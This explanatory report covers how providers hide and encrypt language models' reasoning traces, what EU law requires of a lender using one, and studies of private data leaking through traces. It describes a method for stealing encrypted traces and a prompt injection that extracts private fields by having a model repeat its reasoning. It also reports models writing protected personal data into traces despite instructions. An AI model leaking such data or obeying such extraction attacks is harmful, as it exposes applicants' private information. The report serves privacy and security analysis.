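# Securing the reasoning traces of deployed language models

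## What a reasoning trace is and where it goes

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. A trace may contain a restatement of the question, a calculation, a false start, or a passage copied from a document the user supplied. Companies now build these models into products that handle private files and recommend decisions about people, and the trace often holds more sensitive material than the answer. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) list tool outputs, user data and secrets from the surrounding context among the contents of traces. Securing a trace means controlling who reads it and where copies are stored, and being able to tell whether anyone has changed it.

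A trace is ordinary model output. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on what is already in the context window, the text the model can take into account at once. A reasoning model generates the trace first, then generates its answer with the trace in its context. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which rewards for good results taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. According to OpenAI's current developer documentation, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Many models also reason in the middle of a task, stopping to call a tool, such as a database query, and reasoning about the result before going on.

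### Four forms of reasoning output

This report uses an invented case as its running example. A lender builds an assistant for its loan officers. The assistant sends an applicant's file (payslips, bank statements, a credit history) to a model that another company runs, and the model recommends approval or refusal. The assistant sends the file through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. The company that runs the model and sells access to it is the provider, the lender is the deployer, and the loan officer is the user. In this case, the applicant's bank statements show monthly payments to an oncology clinic. The model writes in its trace that she may be ill and that her income may fall. It then calculates that debt repayments take 46 per cent of her income and recommends refusal because of the debt.

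This one request can produce four texts. The raw trace is everything the model wrote before answering, including the mention of the clinic. The reasoning summary is a shorter account that a model writes from the trace for people to read, and it might mention the debt but omit the clinic. The encrypted reasoning block is the raw trace in unreadable form, so it contains the clinic too, but the lender cannot see it. The lender's software holds this block and sends it back on later turns. The final answer comes last and may include the model's stated reasons.

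People easily mistake a summary of the reasoning trace for the trace itself. Green (2026), in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, points out that the "thinking" text ChatGPT users see is only a summary, while the API sends an encrypted copy of the actual trace to any application built on it.

### How the raw trace disappeared from view

In early chain-of-thought work, researchers prompted a model to work step by step, and the steps appeared in the output, where anyone could read them. Panfilov and colleagues credit this prompting technique to Wei and colleagues (2022). When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary instead of the reasoning trace.

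Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes OpenAI's reasons for hiding the trace from users: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. OpenAI wanted to be able to read the trace for signs of misbehaviour, and it argued that this works only if nobody trains the model to keep its thoughts polite or compliant. Without that training, the trace may contain things that a company does not want its customers to see. Hiding the trace also protects competitive advantage, since a rival could train its own model on traces it had collected. Willison, who builds software on these models, disliked the decision because it made them harder to interpret.

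Other providers followed at different times. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, whereas the Claude 4 models returned a summary and put the encrypted full text in a separate field. OpenAI continued to show only summaries with the later o3 and o4-mini, and its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason.

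### What the three large providers return now

As of autumn 2026, no setting in the public APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google returns the raw reasoning trace of their proprietary models. The three companies differ in what they return instead.

OpenAI sends a summary only if the client (the software calling the model) requests one, and for its latest models it may first require customers to verify their organisation. OpenAI sends the client the encrypted block by default if it doesn't store the response. If it does store the response, the client can refer to it by an identifier on the next turn, and OpenAI looks up the reasoning itself.

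According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company returns "thinking blocks" with two fields. One holds a summary of the reasoning, and the other, slightly misleadingly named "signature", holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. On newer models, the summary field is empty unless the developer opts in. A request that tries to get the model to reveal its reasoning in the answer may be refused, and the API labels such a refusal "reasoning_extraction".

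Google's *Gemini thinking* describes much the same pair, an encrypted signature that is always present and a summary that is off by default. Google Cloud's *Thinking* first states that the Agent Studio console shows "the full thinking process" but later describes the console's display as a summary. The second description fits everything else Google has published about the API.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
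|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | No | No | No |
| Summary | On request | On request for newer models; by default for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | On request |
| Encrypted block | By default when OpenAI stores nothing | In every thinking block | In every thought step |
| Who keeps the reasoning between turns | OpenAI or the client, as the deployer chooses | The client | Google or the client, as the deployer chooses |
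| What shows the trace's length | A count of reasoning tokens | The bill for output tokens | A count of thought tokens |

As the last row shows, all three companies charge for the full trace rather than the summary, so customers can tell roughly how much the model wrote even when they can't read any of it.

### The life of one trace

Suppose the lender has chosen not to let the provider store anything. The lender's server sends the applicant's file and instructions to the model, which generates the trace on the provider's machines. At that point, only the provider has the trace.

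If the lender asked for a summary, a summarising model now reads the raw trace. At Anthropic, this is a different model from the one that did the reasoning, and the reasoning model never receives the summary. The lender cannot check what the summary left out.

The lender's software then receives the answer, the encrypted block and any summary. The loan officer sees what that software displays, normally the answer and perhaps the summary. The applicant sees only what the lender passes on.

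The block may go back to the provider before the model has made a recommendation, for example when the model needs a fresh credit report. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* compares the block to a "save state". The model pauses, the lender's software fetches the report and returns it with the block, and the model resumes its reasoning where it stopped. Before the model can resume, the provider has to decrypt the block and put the reasoning back into the model's context. Green explains that the client carries the block because many API conversations are not persistent sessions. The provider has the reasoning while it produces a response, but in those conversations the client sends the whole transcript with each request.

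Old reasoning also stays in the model's context longer than it used to. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 ignored reasoning from earlier turns by default, but the GPT-5.6 models take it as input. Recent Claude models and Gemini models from 3.5 Flash on also keep it. The remark about the clinic, written in reply to the loan officer's first question, can therefore still be in context five questions later, when the officer asks about a smaller loan.

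A lender's software often logs each request and response, including the reasoning blocks, for debugging or as evidence. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs that Anthropic's programming tool writes to the user's disk and finding a 600-character signature but no reasoning text. Panfilov and colleagues found that developers often publish such logs, unaware of what the blocks contain.

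Automated monitors may also read the trace. OpenAI runs them on its models' chains of thought, and this monitoring was one of its reasons for keeping the trace unpolished. The provider can run a monitor on the raw text, but a lender that wants to monitor its own assistant can use only the summary, the answer and the actions the assistant takes.

Deletion is the messiest stage because the copies are not all deleted at the same time. Some customers sign up for zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no record of the exchange. But OpenAI sends the encrypted block to the client in this setting, among others, so the lasting copy of the reasoning is in the lender's own systems, where the lender can't read it because only the provider has the key. If the lender's retention policy covers "customer data" and nobody has thought of the blocks as customer data, they may stay in a log for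 years.

In stored mode, the provider keeps the copy of the reasoning. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a developer on OpenAI's forum complained in 2025 that the API would not return the encrypted content of a response OpenAI had stored, so a conversation could not be resumed after 30 days. This is one user's account, and an old one, but it suggests that a deployer in stored mode can lose the reasoning at a time the provider sets.

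With open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, most of this division disappears because whoever operates the model can read the trace as plain text. The forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)* lists a field in OpenAI's data format for clear-text reasoning, used for the company's open-weight GPT-OSS models. If the lender ran such a model on its own servers, it would be both provider and deployer. It could read the remark about the clinic, search for others like it and delete them, so it would have no excuse for not knowing about them. If it rented the model from a hosting company, that company could read the traces too.

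### Who wants what from a trace

The provider wants to keep the trace from competitors and to read it for signs of trouble. The lender needs the assistant to keep working from one turn to the next, and wants to know why when it goes wrong. The loan officer wants to know whether to trust the recommendation. The applicant, who has no account with the provider and may not know that a model read her file, wants as few people as possible to read about the clinic, but she also wants to know whether it counted against her. An auditor, from a regulator or the lender itself, wants a complete and unaltered record, possibly years later. An attacker may want to steal the provider's methods or the applicant's data, or to change the recommendation.

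In information security, such demands fall under three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can read the information. Integrity means that the information is authentic and that nobody has altered it without authority. Availability means that authorised parties can get and use it when they need it.

Unusually, the encryption keeps the text confidential from the lender, which stores it. This protects the provider's methods. It also protects the applicant from a curious employee who browses the logs, but only until someone finds a way to get the block decrypted, and Panfilov and colleagues found one.

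A trace's integrity has two parts. First, neither the lender nor someone who has broken into its systems should be able to edit the reasoning before it goes back to the model. The encryption protects against this by letting the provider reject any altered block. Second, a block should return only to the conversation it came from. An unaltered block from another applicant's file would contain reasoning about the wrong person. To prevent this, providers have started to tie blocks to their user and conversation, a measure known as context binding.

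Panfilov and colleagues name three aims behind the encrypted design: confidentiality, integrity, and statelessness, which saves the provider the cost of storage. Availability is not among them, and this causes problems for deployers. With Gemini 3 models, a request that omits a required signature during a tool call fails with an error. OpenAI removes old reasoning when a customer switches to another model family and, from GPT-6.2 on, when the end user's identifier changes. If the lender gives each loan officer a separate identifier, it loses the reasoning when one officer hands a case to another. An auditor has even less access, because only the provider can decrypt the blocks.

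The three properties can also conflict. Suppose the lender, to protect privacy, redacts the clinic's name from the bank statements in an open conversation. On GPT-6.2 and later, this counts as a change to the history, and the API drops the reasoning that followed it. On recent Claude models, the request can fail. If the lender had logged the original block before the change, the clinic's name would still be in the log.

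## What transparency and explainability rules require

The applicant wants to know whether the clinic counted against her, and the auditor wants a complete record of how the refusal came about. European law gives each of them some claim on the lender, but the claims differ. One set of rules covers keeping records of what an AI system did. Others cover telling the organisation that uses the system how it works, letting a human supervise it, and explaining a decision to the person it affects.

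People often confuse these four duties, and a readable reasoning trace makes that easy because it looks like both a record and an explanation. None of the rules expressly requires anyone to give the raw trace to the lender or the applicant. A trace would help with record-keeping and supervision, but even the complete trace would probably not be an adequate explanation for the applicant.

Most of these rules predate hidden traces, and only one, a voluntary EU code, mentions chains of thought. Applying the others to a trace requires interpretation, and the main court rulings concern older kinds of scoring systems.

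### What the guidelines mean by transparency

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) summarises the guidelines' three parts of transparency. Traceability means keeping records of the data and processes behind an output. Communication means making sure people know when they are dealing with a machine. Explainability means giving an account of the technical and human processes behind a decision, including why the organisation uses the system at all.

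The expert group wanted decisions with a significant impact to be explainable "to the extent possible". Where a model is too opaque to explain, the group accepted substitutes such as traceability and auditing. The guidelines are not binding, but this fallback is sensible because a lender that can't explain its model needs better records, and an encrypted reasoning block is of little use as a record.

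The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines these terms differently in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). It uses transparency to mean what happened in a system, explainability to mean how the system reached a decision, and interpretability to mean why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user. In the lender's case, a log showing that the model received the file and recommended refusal provides transparency. The loan officer, who has to act on the recommendation, mostly needs to know why the model made it and what it means.

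NIST defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation. A trace is text that those mechanisms produced, so it is evidence about them, though it reads like an answer to both "how" and "why". The quality of that evidence depends on the trace's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what produced the answer.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes it as a certifiable framework covering governance, risk assessment and continual improvement. Controls in its annex require the organisation to give users the information they need and to decide when to record event logs, which it must do at least while the system is in use. The organisation chooses what the logs contain, so it could be certified without logging any reasoning.

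### Who owes the duties, and from when

The binding rules are in two EU regulations, the AI Act of 2024 and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes assessing a person's creditworthiness. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but never one that profiles people. The lender's assistant profiles applicants when it judges from their bank statements whether they can repay a loan, so it is high-risk even though a loan officer makes the final decision.

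The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, an annotated copy of the Act's logging rule, defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, including for their own use. The lender did this when it built the assistant, so it is both the provider of the high-risk system (the "system provider" from here on) and the deployer. The company that runs the model supplies a component. It has its own duties as the maker of a general-purpose model, but the duties to keep logs and enable oversight fall on the lender, which can't read the trace.

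These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026, moved the starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. They did not change the wording of the articles on logs, information for deployers, oversight or explanation.

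The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in service on the starting date until their design changes significantly. A lender that launches its assistant in early 2027 might therefore run it for years without these duties. That depends largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change, which the amendments don't address. Such replacements will be common because providers regularly retire old models.

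Article 25(4) is less conspicuous but may matter more for traces. It requires a system provider and the company that supplies its model to set out in a written agreement what information, technical access and other assistance the system provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty finable. This agreement is the lender's best way to get access to a trace. For example, the lender could ask the model's supplier to promise to decrypt particular blocks when an authority demands them.

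In reply, the provider could reasonably point out that Article 25(4) measures the assistance by "the generally acknowledged state of the art", and that no large provider's public API returns raw traces. It could also argue that the lender can comply without them. Both arguments are interpretations, and the second depends on what each duty requires.

### Keeping records

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents, including the start and end time of each use, for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, but not for other high-risk uses such as credit assessment.

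System providers and deployers must each keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control", unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets this duty for providers (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*), and Article 26 sets it for deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). A lender already subject to EU financial services law keeps the logs with the documentation that law requires.

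Article 12 doesn't mention reasoning, and a lender could keep an adequate log without recording any. The log might record the time, the model version, the documents sent, each tool call, the recommendation and the loan officer's decision. An auditor could use it to reconstruct what happened to the applicant's file, but wouldn't find the model's remark that she may be ill. That remark may be the most important thing the model wrote for identifying risks, so a readable trace would be useful even though Article 12 doesn't require one.

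The encrypted block is harder to classify. On a narrow reading, Article 12 concerns records of events, and a block is model output in transit, so the lender may delete it when the conversation ends. On a wide reading, the lender must keep the block because the system generated it automatically and the lender stored it. The narrow reading seems better because Article 12 ties logs to monitoring and finding risks, and the lender can't use data it can't decrypt for either purpose.

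On the wide reading, the phrase about control could make the scope of a legal duty depend on an API setting that a developer chose for other reasons. The lender arguably controls a reasoning block in its own log, but it hardly controls reasoning that the provider stores.

The provider has no duty under Article 19 to keep this trace, because that article applies to providers of high-risk systems and it supplies only a general-purpose model. So neither company has a clear duty to keep a readable copy, unless their agreement under Article 25(4) creates one.

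Technical standards or European Commission guidelines may eventually clarify whether reasoning belongs in a log. In 2025, the international standards bodies were drafting ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems. If the EU adopts such a standard as a harmonised one and publishes the reference in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers. The 2026 amendments also direct the Commission to write guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of deployers.

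### Informing the deployer

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be designed to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. It also requires each system to come with instructions for use that cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output and, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret its logs.

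A trace can't satisfy the second requirement, because instructions describe how a system behaves in general and a trace concerns one applicant. The instructions should, however, describe the reasoning summary feature, explaining that a model writes the summary, that it may omit things, and that the user can't compare it with the original trace. This is a modest interpretation of "where applicable". The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, also treats explainability techniques as a way to meet several parts of Article 13, covering both the design requirement and the instructions.

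The case for requiring a trace is strongest under the first requirement, but Article 13 probably doesn't require one. The lender could reasonably complain that a system isn't sufficiently transparent if it reasons for thousands of tokens that nobody at the lender may read. However, Article 13 requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency", judged by whether deployers can interpret the output and meet their own obligations. It also applies to every kind of high-risk system, including ones that never write out any reasoning and so could not comply if a trace were required.

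In the running example, the lender is both system provider and deployer, so this duty has it writing instructions for itself. The duty would matter more if the lender had bought the assistant from a software company, which would then have to give the lender the instructions despite knowing no more about the hidden trace than the lender does.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation explaining the models' capabilities and limits. The documentation must cover matters such as the format of inputs and outputs, but it need not include reasoning traces, and makers can protect their trade secrets. A lender should still ask questions such as whether reasoning from one answer stays in context for the next, and what the summarising model leaves out.

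### Enabling human oversight

The oversight rules concern the loan officer. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who supervise a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Article 26 adds that the deployer must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. An officer whose manager expects her to accept every recommendation doesn't have that authority, no matter how much information the system shows her.

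Article 14 links correct interpretation to "the interpretation tools and methods available". Since the lender can't see the raw trace, the summary is the obvious candidate. A lender that leaves the summary switched off should give its officers another tool or method.

It may well be better for the assistant to display the monthly repayments it counted, the income it used, and a link from each figure to the payslip or bank statement it came from. The officer can then check the 46 per cent herself, so the trace is unnecessary for arithmetic of this kind. If the model counted a loan that the applicant paid off in March, she will find the mistake, whereas a paragraph of fluent reasoning might repeat it.

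In the clinic's case, the figures on the screen would look the same whether or not the model had considered the applicant's health. An officer who read the raw trace would see the remark about the applicant's health and could ask whether it had influenced the recommendation. If she read only the summary, she might never learn of it. Traces are therefore useful for oversight, especially when the risk is an improper consideration rather than an arithmetic error.

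Article 14 requires that supervisors can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, but its wording does not require them to resist it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming this bias in a statute. A persuasive summary could make an officer more ready to accept a refusal, so the lender might satisfy the part about interpretation while making the bias worse.

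A lender can count how often its officers overrule the assistant to help check whether they are still scrutinising its recommendations. The law firm DLA Piper recommends that companies record and analyse overrides, and feed patterns of disagreement back into monitoring and training. If officers overrule the assistant in one case out of a thousand, the assistant may be excellent, or the officers may have stopped looking. To tell which, the lender could have a second person review a sample of files without seeing the recommendation, and compare the results. Neither the count nor the second review requires a reasoning trace.

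### Explaining the decision to the applicant

The applicant, by contrast, can't inspect the system or its logs. Article 26 requires the deployer to tell her that it uses a high-risk system in making decisions about her. This notice is much like the expert group's "communication" and doesn't explain the refusal.

The applicant can seek the reasons for a refusal under the European Commission's *Article 86*. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of most Annex III systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A human's involvement doesn't remove the right. The applicant could argue that a refusal affects her right to non-discrimination,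 especially if she suspects that her illness played a part.

A good answer to her would be short. The lender might write that an AI model read her payslips, bank statements and credit history and recommended refusal, and that a loan officer reviewed the file and agreed. The lender would then explain that existing debt repayments take 46 per cent of her income, above a limit of, say, 40 per cent, and list the debts it counted. None of this comes from the trace. The first part describes the lender's own procedure, which the model has little information about.

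But the letter would be wrong if the clinic payments had also influenced the refusal, and the lender can't rule that out by reading a summary. It can test for this by replacing the clinic payments in a copy of the file with payments of the same size to a shop, running both versions several times, and comparing the recommendations. If the system recommends approval noticeably more often without the clinic payments, the lender has evidence of an influence that the summary did not reveal, and it has to change the letter. This test works whether or not the trace is faithful.

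It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies. Before the amendments, Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) told consumers that the right would start on 2 August 2026. The amendments postponed only three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Chapter IX therefore appears to keep the general starting date of August 2026 in the consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

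Two points weaken that reading. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed until December 2027, so until then there may be no "high-risk AI system" for Article 86 to apply to. The exemption for older systems is also broad enough to exempt them from everything in the Act except its prohibitions. A cautious lender would answer requests now, but an applicant who relied on Article 86 alone today couldn't be sure that it applied.

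#### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The GDPR has applied since 2018, so people don't have to wait for the AI Act to ask about automated decisions. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives them the right to learn whether automated decision-making has taken place and, if so, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to be told the significance and likely consequences of the decision-making for them.

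The loan officer's role makes this right harder for her to use, because the right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and the lender will say that a human decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited that defense in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it. If the lender's officers almost always follow the assistant's recommendations, the same reasoning might apply to them. That would extend the ruling, though, because the score in *SCHUFA* came from a separate company.

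In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), the Court explained what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment, and she asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, how it had reached the result. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data.

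The Court also said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that a company might instead tell the person the extent to which different data about her would have changed the result. In the loan case, that could mean telling the applicant that the recommendation would have been approval if her repayments had taken less than 40 per cent of her income.

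A raw trace is a poor explanation under this ruling. Its length and false starts make it resemble the detailed account of every step that the Court rejected. It also may not reflect the principles "actually applied", and may omit what would have changed the result. A summary is concise, but someone at the lender must still check that it is true. The Court was considering a conventional scoring system, so extending its reasoning to language models is interpretation. But the Court said the right exists to give people the information they need to contest the decision, and that purpose applies to both technologies.

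Schmude and colleagues similarly connect explanation with the ability to challenge a decision, drawing on the expert group's guidelines and the wider literature. They add that many policy texts leave open whether an explanation should cover the single case or the system as a whole, and whether it should come before or after the decision. The ruling narrows the first question for the GDPR, since it concerns how a company used one person's data. If the lender's letter lists the debts it counted, the applicant can reply that one of them belongs to someone else, which she can't do if the letter refers only to "affordability".

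#### When the logic is a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had invoked trade secrets, and Austrian law normally blocked access that would endanger a trade secret. The Court rejected such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

This procedure assumes that the company facing the request has the information. But the lender can't read the trace, and any secret in it belongs to the provider. Under the GDPR, the provider will often be the lender's "processor", a company that handles personal data on another's behalf. Their contract must then require the provider to help the lender answer people's requests as far as possible. Whether that help includes decrypting a trace for an authority is an open question, so a lender would do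 better to raise it before signing the contract.

The applicant might have a stronger claim to the sentence about the clinic as personal data than as an explanation. The same article also gives her a right to a copy of the personal data that the lender processes about her, and the Court has held that personal data include opinions and assessments of a person. The model's remark that she may be ill appears to be such an assessment. Storage counts as processing, so her request probably covers a block in the lender's log. But the Court also requires the copy to be intelligible, and the lender can't make it intelligible without the provider.

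#### Which right comes first

Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, published an opinion piece arguing that the article can still be useful even if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation. The lender's case supports that view, because a loan officer's genuine review takes the decision outside the main GDPR rule but not outside Article 86.

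For consumer loans, a more specific law may take precedence. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, whose national rules apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers the right to human intervention when a lender's assessment involves automated processing. This right includes a clear explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the processing. The directive also bars lenders from using health data to assess creditworthiness. So if the clinic payments influenced the refusal as a sign of illness, explaining the decision would not fix the breach.

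### The duties applied to the lender

None of the texts in the table mentions reasoning traces. The first four columns show how each text applies to the lender's case, and the last column is interpretation.

| Duty | Rule and starting date | Who owes it | Who receives it | Does a trace satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping records | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26; 2 December 2027 | The lender, as system provider and deployer | The lender's own monitors; authorities on request | Useful if readable. An encrypted block alone is insufficient. |
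| Informing the deployer | AI Act, Article 13; 2 December 2027 | The system provider: here the lender, otherwise its software supplier | The deployer | Insufficient. Instructions describe the system, and a trace covers one case. |
| Enabling oversight | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26; 2 December 2027 | The lender, as system provider and deployer | The loan officer | Useful, above all for spotting improper considerations. Insufficient without the power to override. |
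| Explaining the decision | AI Act, Article 86; 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027, depending on the reading | The lender, as deployer | The applicant | Insufficient. It omits the lender's own procedure and the officer's part. |
| Explaining automated logic | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h); already applies | The lender, as the company responsible for the data | The applicant, if the decision counts as automated | Insufficient. It is too long and may not reflect the principles applied. |

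The lender is both the system provider and the deployer here because it built its own assistant. If it had bought the assistant, the supplier would owe the design duties under Articles 12 to 14, and the lender would still have to store the logs it controls, appoint supervisors and answer the applicant.

### Who can ask for the raw trace

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which model makers can sign to show how they meet the AI Act, explicitly mentions chains of thought. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, those that could cause large-scale harm. Signatories agree to give independent external evaluators free access to the most capable versions of these models and, where available, to their chains of thought. The code also lists chain-of-thought transparency among the emerging safety measures a company might adopt.

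This access would not help the applicant, because evaluators look for dangerous abilities and behaviour in the model, and the traces they read come from their own tests. The code also has limited legal force, since according to the 2026 amendments, signing it creates no presumption that a company complies with the Act. But the commitment shows that providers can give selected outsiders access to raw traces while withholding them from customers.

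Public authorities have stronger powers, though not over every company. Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for the Act, can order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it. It can also order the company to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. This wording is broad enough to cover reasoning traces, although it doesn't mention them.

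With some exceptions, the AI Office has these powers when the same company or group makes both the model and the system built on it. They would apply if the provider sold its own credit assistant. The lender's assistant runs on another company's model, so it stays under a national authority, normally the financial supervisor.

The applicant could also take her suspicion to an equality body. Under the amended Article 77, a body that enforces fundamental rights can obtain documents that companies keep under the Act if it needs them for its work. It makes the request through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, which can obtain the documents from the lender. The equality body would then receive the lender's readable logs and possibly some blocks that only the provider can decrypt.

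## How private data leaks through reasoning

Even if only the provider can decrypt the block containing the model's remark about the clinic, the lender would still prefer that the model had never written it. The lender could tell the assistant to leave health information out of both its reasoning and its answer, but in experiments, models follow such instructions far more often in their answers than in their traces.

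A private detail in a trace does harm when someone reads it, which can happen in several ways. Whoever runs an open-weight model can read its traces. A summary shown to the user may include the detail, and a user can sometimes trick a model into reciting its reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues recovered secrets from session logs that developers had published. The length of a trace can also reveal information, even if nobody reads the text.

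### Why models write down what they should keep private

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025), the study that most later work builds on, tested 13 models as personal assistants. (This is Tommaso Green, not Matthew Green, the cryptographer who wrote *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*.) All 13 were open models, because proprietary ones rarely show their raw traces. In the main test, each prompt gave the model an invented person's profile with 26 fields, such as name, age and health conditions, and a task, such as booking a restaurant table. The prompt then asked for one of the fields, which the model should share only if the task called for it. Combining 20 profiles, 26 fields and eight tasks made 4,160 prompts. A second test had the models carry out tasks on simulated websites.

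The prompt also told the models to write placeholders instead of real values in their reasoning, but they almost never did. DeepSeek-R1 used placeholders most often, in about 5 per cent of its traces, and the other seven reasoning models used them in roughly 1 per cent or fewer. Real values appeared in 19 to 78 per cent of traces, depending on the model.

To find out why, Green and colleagues labelled 200 leaks, half from traces and half from answers. In 74.8 per cent of the trace leaks, the model simply recalled one piece of private data. For example, when asked for the user's age, it writes that the user is 34 before considering whether to share it. They compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. In another 16.5 per cent, the model recalled several fields at once, and in 6.8 per cent it referred to the user by name.

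A more mundane explanation is that developers mostly train models on the quality of their answers. Few train the trace to follow instructions, and OpenAI has a reason not to because it wants to monitor unpolished reasoning. Restating the facts of a problem is also a sensible way to start solving it. The lender's model has to write down the applicant's income to calculate that repayments take 46 per cent of it. The calculation doesn't require the clinic payments, but a model that works through a bank statement line by line will come across them.

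The leaks in answers had different causes. In 39.8 per cent of them, the model misjudged what the situation called for, and in 10.9 per cent it assumed that anyone who asked could be trusted. Better judgement would prevent many of these leaks, but it wouldn't stop a model from writing the age down before it made that judgement. The sample is small and the authors labelled it themselves, though simple recollection leads by too much for a few disputed labels to change the result.

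On average, 5.55 per cent of answers also contained stray text from the reasoning trace. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused to give a user's age, then began reasoning again in the answer and wrote that the user was 41. The researchers also tried a simple prompt injection, an added instruction to repeat anything in the context that began with a typical reasoning opener such as "Okay,". In 24.7 per cent of cases, this extracted at least one private field that the same attack on the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) had not.

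### More careful answers, fuller traces

Green and colleagues then varied how long three of the models reasoned. If a model tried to stop before a set length, they replaced its end-of-thinking marker with a phrase such as "But, wait," and if it reached that length, they ended its reasoning. As the set length rose from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the privacy of the answers improved by an average of 9.85 percentage points, but the share of traces that used private data rose by 12.35 points. Two of the models also became less useful because they started to withhold data that they should have shared.

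*Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) varied the limit on reasoning and found a somewhat different pattern. In most of the models tested, leakage jumped with any reasoning at all and then levelled off. Only OpenAI's o3 kept leaking more as the limit rose, partly because low limits cut its responses short. Shorter reasoning may therefore reduce leakage, but the lender can't count on it.

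Newer studies measure leaks in the trace and the answer together. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested Apertus, an open Swiss model, and five other model families in settings such as a hospital portal and a tax office. The system prompt held three invented records, one belonging to the logged-in user, and a rule against revealing the other two. The user made ordinary requests in one of six languages. Some were direct, and others were baits, such as giving a false social security number for another person and asking the model to correct it.

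Four of the families have a reasoning mode. Across their eight models, between 3 and 49 per cent of complete replies contained protected data only in the trace. Otroshi Shahreza then added the sentence "Do not repeat any personal data in your reasoning either" to the rule for seven of the models. The addition did not significantly reduce these leaks in any of the seven, and in Olmo 3 7B Think they rose from 13 to 17 per cent. Up to 32 per cent of that model's replies to questions unrelated to anyone's data, such as the deadline for a form, also contained other people's records.

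A model can infer a private fact by combining documents that don't reveal it individually. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 1,000 tasks in which a model consults several tools, none of which reveals the secret alone. In one example, an assistant preparing an expense report combines a restaurant bill, a calendar entry, a recruiter's contact card and a search about non-compete clauses, and concludes that the user is looking for a new job. The lender's model could do the same with pharmacy payments, a dip in wages and parking charges near a hospital, even if the clinic's name appeared nowhere.

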